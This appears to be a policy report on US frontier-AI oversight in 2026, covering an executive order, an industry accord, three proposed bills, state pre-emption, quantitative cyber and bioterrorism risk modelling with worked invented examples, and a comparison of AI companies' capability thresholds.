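Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* argues that the review may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government also has other powers, such as export controls. It placed these on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and lifted them only around the start of July, after a standoff with the company, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A restriction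 like this can determine who gets a model even though no law requires approval. It also gives companies less certainty than a licensing law would, because the government has published no test that they could pass to avoid it.

The administration briefed selected companies on the procedure in August, but the companies still did not know how long a review would take, who would examine the models or what the government wanted to learn, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

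On 29 September, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord that Trump described as corporate "self-policing". The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones gives an auditor the power to stop a release.

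Some members of Congress want to make federal review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

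### Three bills that would go further

Three broader bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them in early December:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
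| Approval before release | Not required | Required | No general licence, but models must meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release |
| Power to block | Yes; in the July version, only for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes, including by withholding approval | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

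The MONITOR Act changes what happens if the regulator does nothing. When a law requires approval, a model the regulator hasn't examined stays unreleased, whereas in the EU the company can release it unless the regulator steps in. But requiring approval lets an understaffed regulator hold up harmless models for months. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill avoids such delays by setting a deadline, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the NSA missed it.

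Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits the export controls on Anthropic's models better than it fits the June order, which rules out a licensing system. Companies may already feel they can't refuse a review, but the Act would give the government the legal power to require one.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to outside evaluators. The version that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July would license independent organisations to check whether companies adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing evaluators can update their methods faster than lawmakers can rewrite a statute, and that the government can revoke an unreliable evaluator's licence. But revocation comes too late for a model the evaluator has already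 cleared, and companies that can choose their evaluator may prefer a lenient one. Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Fathom also criticised the July bill for letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", a condition that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes. Fathom wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. An assessment might show that a company's safeguards were poor long before anyone could call a catastrophe imminent. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

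Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. The government would write the standards and do the testing, so companies could no longer decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

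The bill's drawback is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, companies would not face most of its measures until mid-2028. The bill is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

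OpenAI also supports a binding national framework with mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have business reasons for this as well as safety ones, because mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the US market.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal law could still displace the state rules, which is known as pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has so far declined to pre-empt the state rules. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

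Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and lawmakers from both parties opposed the order, and that many critics questioned its legal basis. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order cannot block states from legislating.

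The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Technology companies want a single national standard instead of a different law in each state. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the case for pre-emption is weaker for frontier models because New York rewrote its law to match California's.

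Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The July text would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as risk transparency and audits, which would probably have ruled out the minimum standards in New York's pending bill. Under the November outline, New York could adopt those standards if they protected people better than the federal rules did. Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws.

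## Estimating severity and likelihood

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's law prescribes a method for estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Tests can show that an AI model writes convincing fraudulent emails, but to estimate what those emails would cost in a year, an assessor needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to harm, with an estimate for each step. Several of the most detailed risk models published so far deal with cybercrime, where the harm is mostly financial and attacks are frequent enough to provide some data.

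### Building a risk model

The assessor first chooses a harm and a unit for measuring it, such as dollars or deaths, and then describes who causes the harm, who suffers it and how it happens. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combines lists of attackers, targets and attack methods. It drops combinations that duplicate others, that AI would make little difference to, or that are unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. It keeps nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

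The basic calculation for each scenario is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to each type of attack with and without AI, and adds up the differences. Murray and colleagues also split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, since AI could draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster.

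In an invented example, a company wants to know how much its new AI model would add to losses from a certain kind of cyber-fraud. Each successful fraud costs the victim $20 million.

| Invented example | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected yearly loss | Added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 200 | 5% | $200 million | |
| With it, best estimate | 300 | 8% | $480 million | $280 million |
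| With it, low estimate | 220 | 5.5% | $242 million | $42 million |
| With it, high estimate | 450 | 12% | $1.08 billion | $880 million |

The extra attempts alone would add $100 million, and the better success rate alone would add $120 million. The other $60 million comes from the higher success rate applying to the extra attempts too.

The high estimate of the added harm is about 21 times the low one, although neither input varies by much more than a factor of two. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the baseline and the $20 million loss as certain. If the loss per fraud could be anywhere from $10 million to $40 million, the added harm would range from $21 million to $1.76 billion. But the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so assessors often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies them,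 and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results. The spread depends on whether the inputs tend to rise and fall together. An AI model that turned out better than expected would probably raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, which makes extreme results more likely.

The chance of success usually depends on several steps. Suppose a fraudster has a 50% chance of getting a reply, then a 40% chance of winning the victim's trust, then a 25% chance of getting the money out. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of success. If the AI model only helps with winning trust, and raises that step to 64%, the total becomes 8%. If it only helped with a step that fraudsters already completed 95% of the time, the total could rise by at most about a twentieth. A risk model can therefore show which step is the bottleneck, and so which ability most needs testing. If an attacker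 can use either of two independent routes, with chances of success a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so routes with chances of 30% and 20% together give 44%.

Breaking an estimate into more steps doesn't always improve it. If an assessor multiplies ten steps together and overestimates each by 25%, the result is more than nine times too high. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) cite evidence that simple models forecast at least as well as complex ones when data is sparse. They also warn that every additional parameter gives the researcher another choice that readers can't easily check.

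### What nuclear power and aerospace offer

Engineers call this kind of work probabilistic risk assessment. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recounts that the nuclear industry was the first to use it on a large scale, and relied on it much more after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. In that accident, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older methods had struggled to predict.

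Engineers combine event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows each branch of what could happen next. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to map their risks in similar detail, including risks found through open-ended attempts to make a model misbehave.

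The method suits AI less well than it suits reactors. An engineer can estimate the risk of a power failure by combining the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with further training. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. Criminals also adapt, so a fraud scenario from two years ago may describe a scheme they no longer use.

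Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in bands that each span roughly a factor of ten. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a ten-level matrix that combines bands of likelihood with bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. To place a scenario in a likelihood band, the assessor multiplies the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example, chances of 50%, 10% and 2% would give a likelihood of one in 1,000.

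Bands suit weak evidence because they don't require the assessor to choose between $280 million and $310 million. But they can hide large changes. In the invented example, the added harm could rise from $110 million to $880 million and stay in the $100 million to $1 billion band, while a rise from $990 million to $1.01 billion would move it up a level.

A Bayesian network keeps more of the detail. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the factors that influence it, so new evidence about one factor changes the overall estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) shows how assessors could use one for phishing, by turning a general worry about AI-written messages into variables they can measure and monitor.

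The nuclear industry uses both probability estimates and deterministic analysis, in which engineers check that a plant could cope with a limited set of serious accidents, however unlikely they are. Anyone who cites the industry as a reason to put numbers on AI risk should also mention deterministic analysis, since it still works when the probabilities are wrong.

### Where the inputs come from

Past incidents are the natural baseline, but most victims never report them. Anterola and colleagues cite the FBI's count of $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and builds its own from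 a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on cybersecurity. About $100 billion of the total is spending on defence. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) reports a similar gap for scams, with $15.9 billion in reported losses against estimates of over $500 billion.

The baseline is too uncertain for anyone to check small effects, even after they occur. If AI raised the cost of cybercrime by 10%, or about $50 billion, Lukosiute and colleagues' interval would be 18 times as wide as the increase. They conclude that AI-driven increases of this kind cannot be detected directly from the data.

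Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. Insurers and academics have often modelled what an attack costs, but estimates of how likely one is remain largely qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). One reason is that attackers don't publish their failures. If the police in the invented example knew about all ten successful frauds but only half of the 200 attempts, they would calculate a 10% success rate instead of 5%. Their estimate of the baseline loss would still be right, because the undercounted attempts and the inflated success rate cancel out. But they would expect 100 additional attempts to cost $200 million instead of $100 million.

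Old data also describes criminals who had little help from AI. Jackson and colleagues recount how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Few statistics separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how many attacks on large financial firms involved AI.

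When data is lacking, assessors ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for power plants. Murray and colleagues used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, required 50 such estimates from each expert.

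Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have been less certain. Some were, but for others, uncertainty had almost no link to distance from the average. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for crime without AI and gave a figure for AI-assisted crime that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

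Because human experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts and estimate the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this may be only because the same model produced all five sets of estimates.

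The third source is tests of the AI model itself. Murray and colleagues asked experts how real attacks would be affected if an AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the manipulation of people that many frauds depend on, so they used the hacking scores there too. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench because the best models scored about 93%, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

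Anterola and colleagues relied instead on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise chance of success for the formula, since two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The score also depends on how much computing power the tester allows, and every attempt starts with the same access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Trials that measure how much an AI model helps people carry out attacks would provide more direct evidence, though nobody can run a realistic one with state spies.

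### What recent risk models have found

Access to the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur invoice fraud. AI appeared to reduce losses from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies, but this was partly an artefact of the ranges used. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very large losses, which pulled up the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where they expected little change in the crimes themselves.

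In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates describe the risk before any safeguards, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. They also leave out improvements in defence.

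Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, studied a single threat in more depth: worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) that destroy or lock data. They estimate that two such attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Both used hacking tools that had leaked from the NSA within the previous two months, which suggests that developing such tools had been the main bottleneck.

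The researchers multiplied each type of attacker's capability by its willingness to attack and by the likely damage. They also surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) in each round. The respondents considered a scenario in which anyone could download an AI without safeguards, and the AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such tools within three months.

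| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | In the hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Both groups expected a large relative increase, but the absolute numbers are less reliable. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' 12% estimate to calculate expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the first major worm, with a 90% range of $470 million to $12 billion. When asked about damage from all such worms, the experts gave a median of $15 billion. Later and smaller worms could explain some of the gap, but Halstead and Righetti find the higher figure implausible because past worms of this kind have caused an average of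 around $1 billion in damage a year. They put more weight on their other methods, including the risk model, which implied that the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but these forecasts soon looked doubtful. Within months of the survey, Anthropic had developed Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would reach that level. An assessor can estimate the harm from a capability reasonably well and still be wrong by years about when it will arrive.

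Anterola and colleagues calculated that to keep a model like Mythos from adding more than $1 billion a year in cybercrime, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access allows. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. That figure scales with their $500 billion baseline, so using the ends of Lukosiute and colleagues' interval instead would give a range of $13 billion to $133 billion. Anterola and colleagues say that their other inputs, including the number of attacks and the chance of success, are their own assumptions. Their result is therefore better evidence that the added harm could exceed $1 billion a year than of its actual size.

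For biology, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (December 2025) also starts from a hypothetical test result, in which AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. If a further study of the practical side of an attack also gave significant results, the yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths, or $120 billion in damage, a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

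### The dispute over numbers

People who favor numerical estimates argue that numbers make it easier to see assumptions that words conceal. If one reviewer calls a risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate", they may disagree about the number of attackers, the damage, or only what the words mean. In the worm survey, Halstead and Righetti could see that respondents disagreed sharply about how willing states were to attack and how capable mid-level criminals were, so they knew which questions to research next.

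Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and none appears, the modelers know they made a mistake. This argument is good for large effects but much weaker for a 10% increase, which would be lost in the noise of the cybercrime data. It does not help at all with a catastrophe that nobody expects in most years.

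The case against numerical estimates is that readers forget how uncertain they are. Halstead and Righetti, who favour quantification, concede that deep uncertainty can make a single figure misleading and that people may give it too much weight. Someone who hears "0.6%" may mistake it for a measurement. For bioterrorism, the historical record can't confirm even the order of magnitude. Fifty years without an epidemic caused by bioterrorism would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 6%, which is far higher than either 0.1% or 0.6%.

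Anterola and colleagues reached a different conclusion from GovAI about this evidence. They applied their cybercrime method to biology, found the evidence too thin to support a defensible number, and listed what was missing. Other catastrophes raise the same difficulty. One report summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* considers a cyberattack that leaves around 100 million Americans without power for about a week. This would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a power grid so far, so past attacks are of very little use for estimating its likelihood.

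The sceptics are right that such numbers cannot show that a rare catastrophe is unlikely enough to accept. But a company that releases a model because it considers the risk "low" is also relying on an estimate of the probability, and one that is harder for outsiders to dispute. Halstead and Righetti recommend using numbers alongside qualitative judgement, which seems right as long as the estimate is given with its range. The range also shows when the uncertainty affects the decision. In the invented fraud example, a company willing to accept $1 billion in added losses could release the model anywhere in the range from $42 million to $880 million, while one with a limit of $500 million would need better evidence first.

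### Why expected value is not enough for catastrophes

Expected value works well for harms that happen often. In the invented example, 300 attempts with an 8% success rate give an average of 24 successful frauds a year. If the attempts are independent, in most years there will be between 15 and 33, so the actual loss will usually be reasonably close to the expected $480 million. Expected value also includes harm that builds up through many small incidents, which a single-incident limit like California's misses.

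Expected deaths per year describe rare disasters poorly. GovAI's figure of 10,000 expected deaths a year, for example, reflects an epidemic that would kill roughly two million people on average, with no epidemic of this kind in more than 99 years out of 100. A society that can absorb a steady yearly loss may not be able to recover from the same total loss all at once.

The estimate also depends on the numbers people know least about. In the worm survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance of total damage between $100 million and $1 billion in a year without further AI progress, and a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If typical losses in the two bands are $300 million and $3 trillion, the first band adds $60 million to the expected damage and the second adds about $2.9 billion, nearly 50 times as much. No one has the experience to tell a 0.095% chance from a 0.19%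 chance, yet using the higher figure would add another $2.9 billion to the expected damage.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. Experts find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate an average, so the researchers suggest modelling those events separately. They also think decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. A company could report the chances of losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in a year, each with its range, alongside the expected loss. For the worst scenarios, it could also use the nuclear industry's second method and check whether its protections would hold, regardless of the attack's estimated probability.

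## Setting the thresholds

Deciding whether to release a model requires both an estimate of harm and a judgment about how much harm is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on three quantities: the computing power used in training, what the model can do, and the risk itself. People ultimately care about the risk, but the other two are much easier to measure, so laws and company policies mostly rely on them.

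| Threshold | What it measures | When a company can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training starts, from the plan | More efficient training methods, and tools or techniques added later |
| Capability | What the model can do, alone or for a user | Once there is a model to test | How many people would misuse it, how well safeguards work and how much harm would follow |
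| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Once there is a risk model, and again whenever safeguards or access change | The model's benefits; the estimates are also unreliable |

Koessler and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer study. The EU and California use theirs in roughly this way, to decide which developers have extra duties. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

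OpenAI has suggested perplexity as another early measure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits based on perplexity, combined with other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

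### The case for starting from risk

A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in other industries set such numbers. Besides the one-in-a-billion limit in US aviation, Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules, under which a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A plant between the two limits may run, but its operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A similar middle zone could suit AI, because risk estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is above or below a single threshold.

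Koessler and colleagues argue that no one can tell from a capability threshold alone whether the risk below it is acceptable. They want companies to decide first how much risk to tolerate, then use a risk model to work out which capability would push risk past that limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Companies would then make their decisions mainly by testing for that capability. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way, to determine which safety measures are adequate.

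A company that sets its limit on harm in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model poses. It can also compare cyberattacks and bioweapons on the same scale and spend its safety budget accordingly. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, the company can switch to better ones without rewriting its rules.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this, so they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds and decisions but not determine either. They would rely more on the estimates if the estimates improved.

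A related worry is that a risk threshold rewards a company for producing low estimates. This seems the more serious problem in practice, because developers do most of the estimating and can change the result by adjusting a single input. Publishing the inputs would help, since outsiders could then dispute each one.

AI models also have so many uses that a limit on harm leaves out much of what matters. Someone has to weigh the harm against the benefits and the cost of safeguards, and decide how cautious to be when all three are uncertain. Companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, even if they don't state a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make them, but encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

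### From a tolerated loss to a test score

The invented fraud example shows how to derive a capability threshold. Without the AI model, expected losses are $200 million a year. With it, criminals make 300 attempts a year instead of 200, and each success costs the victim $20 million. Suppose the company will tolerate at most $160 million in added losses, for a total of $360 million. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then:

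300 × p × $20 million ≤ $360 million

p ≤ $360 million ÷ $6 billion = 6%

A model that raises the success rate to 8% exceeds the threshold. Expected losses would be $480 million, $120 million more than the company tolerates. The threshold is 6%, only one percentage point above the rate fraudsters achieve without the model, because the 100 extra attempts already add $100 million in expected losses at the old success rate. The remaining $60 million of the tolerated increase allows for one more percentage point.

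Nobody can observe the real success rate before release, so the company has to turn the 6% into something it can test. If the model only helps fraudsters win the victim's trust, the success rate for that step can rise from 40% to 48% before the overall rate reaches 6%. The other steps, getting a reply and getting the money out, stay at 50% and 25%, and 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.25 = 6%. The company could run a trial in which people use the model to try to win volunteers' trust, and compare their success rate with 48%.

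The threshold is only as reliable as the risk model used to set it. With the example's low estimate of 220 attempts a year, the highest acceptable success rate would be about 8.2%, and the AI model that reaches 8% would pass. With the high estimate of 450 attempts, the highest acceptable rate would be 4%, which is lower than the rate fraudsters achieve without help. The company would then need safeguards even if the AI model made no individual fraud more likely to succeed.

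### Why the trigger belongs below the line

A company that waits for a score of 48% will probably act too late, because tests can miss abilities and models improve after release. The EU's Code requires a safety margin for the same reasons. If the trial could be wrong by two percentage points and later improvements usually add three, the company should add its safeguards at 43%.

With this margin, the company would have to protect a model that scored 45% as if it had exceeded its limit, even though the model would add about $138 million in expected losses, which the company had said it would tolerate. The extra caution is easier to justify for a model whose weights the company plans to publish, since it can't correct an underestimate afterwards. A wide margin also gives the company more time to prepare, which matters because some safeguards take months to build and a model can improve a good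 deal between two rounds of tests.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. The buffer was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

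Anthropic also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The 2024 policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance. Dropping a figure that nobody could measure probably reduced safety only a little, but it left outsiders with no number to hold the company to.

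Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of the company's critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), but it does not publish a fixed buffer.

### What the companies' thresholds say

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Meta |
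|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them. Novel weapons: replaces a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Substantially contributes to a threat scenario, such as small, less skilled groups mastering complex laboratory work |
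| Cyber | No threshold | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Substantially contributes to a scenario, such as exploiting flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find |
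| Automated AI research | Could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI development outpaces the company's ability to evaluate new models |
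| Action | Weapons: keep or extend current protections. AI research: security projects, fuller monitoring, alignment checks and external review | Security controls; for weapons and cyber, also safeguards against misuse before release | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | High: release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: also continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |

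Meta's High and Critical ratings apply to every kind of risk. A model rates High if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of Meta's scenarios. It rates Critical if continuing to develop it could do the same, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk. Meta promises tighter security for both ratings, but for a Critical model it promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It doesn't attach that qualification to its promise for a High model.

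OpenAI's halt is the firmest consequence in the table, but OpenAI also sets the standard for ending it. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and in 2025 the company had not yet worked out what these should be for a Critical model. OpenAI must therefore stop and design safeguards when a model reaches Critical, but it does not have to abandon the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, which makes it the first model to reach that level.

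Anthropic has no cyber threshold, even though its Mythos model is skilled at finding software flaws. The thresholds it does have trigger work on safeguards, and none requires a halt in all circumstances. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a good case that those models are safe.

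Google's plans for reducing severe risks take effect when a model reaches what the company calls a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains and combined AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the tracked levels as an improvement but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

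The thresholds for biology don't specify amounts. Anthropic uses the word "significantly", OpenAI "meaningful" and Meta "substantially", so two companies could see the same ten-point rise in a trial with novices and disagree about whether it meets the threshold. Their baselines are more precise. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against the AI models of 2023, while Meta compares against a world without general-purpose AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, both baselines stay fixed when a rival releases a more dangerous model.

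More precise wording has its own problems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the High cyber threshold vague and pointed out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work, which a threshold defined by automation would miss. It also said the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high, but Astra reached that threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it.

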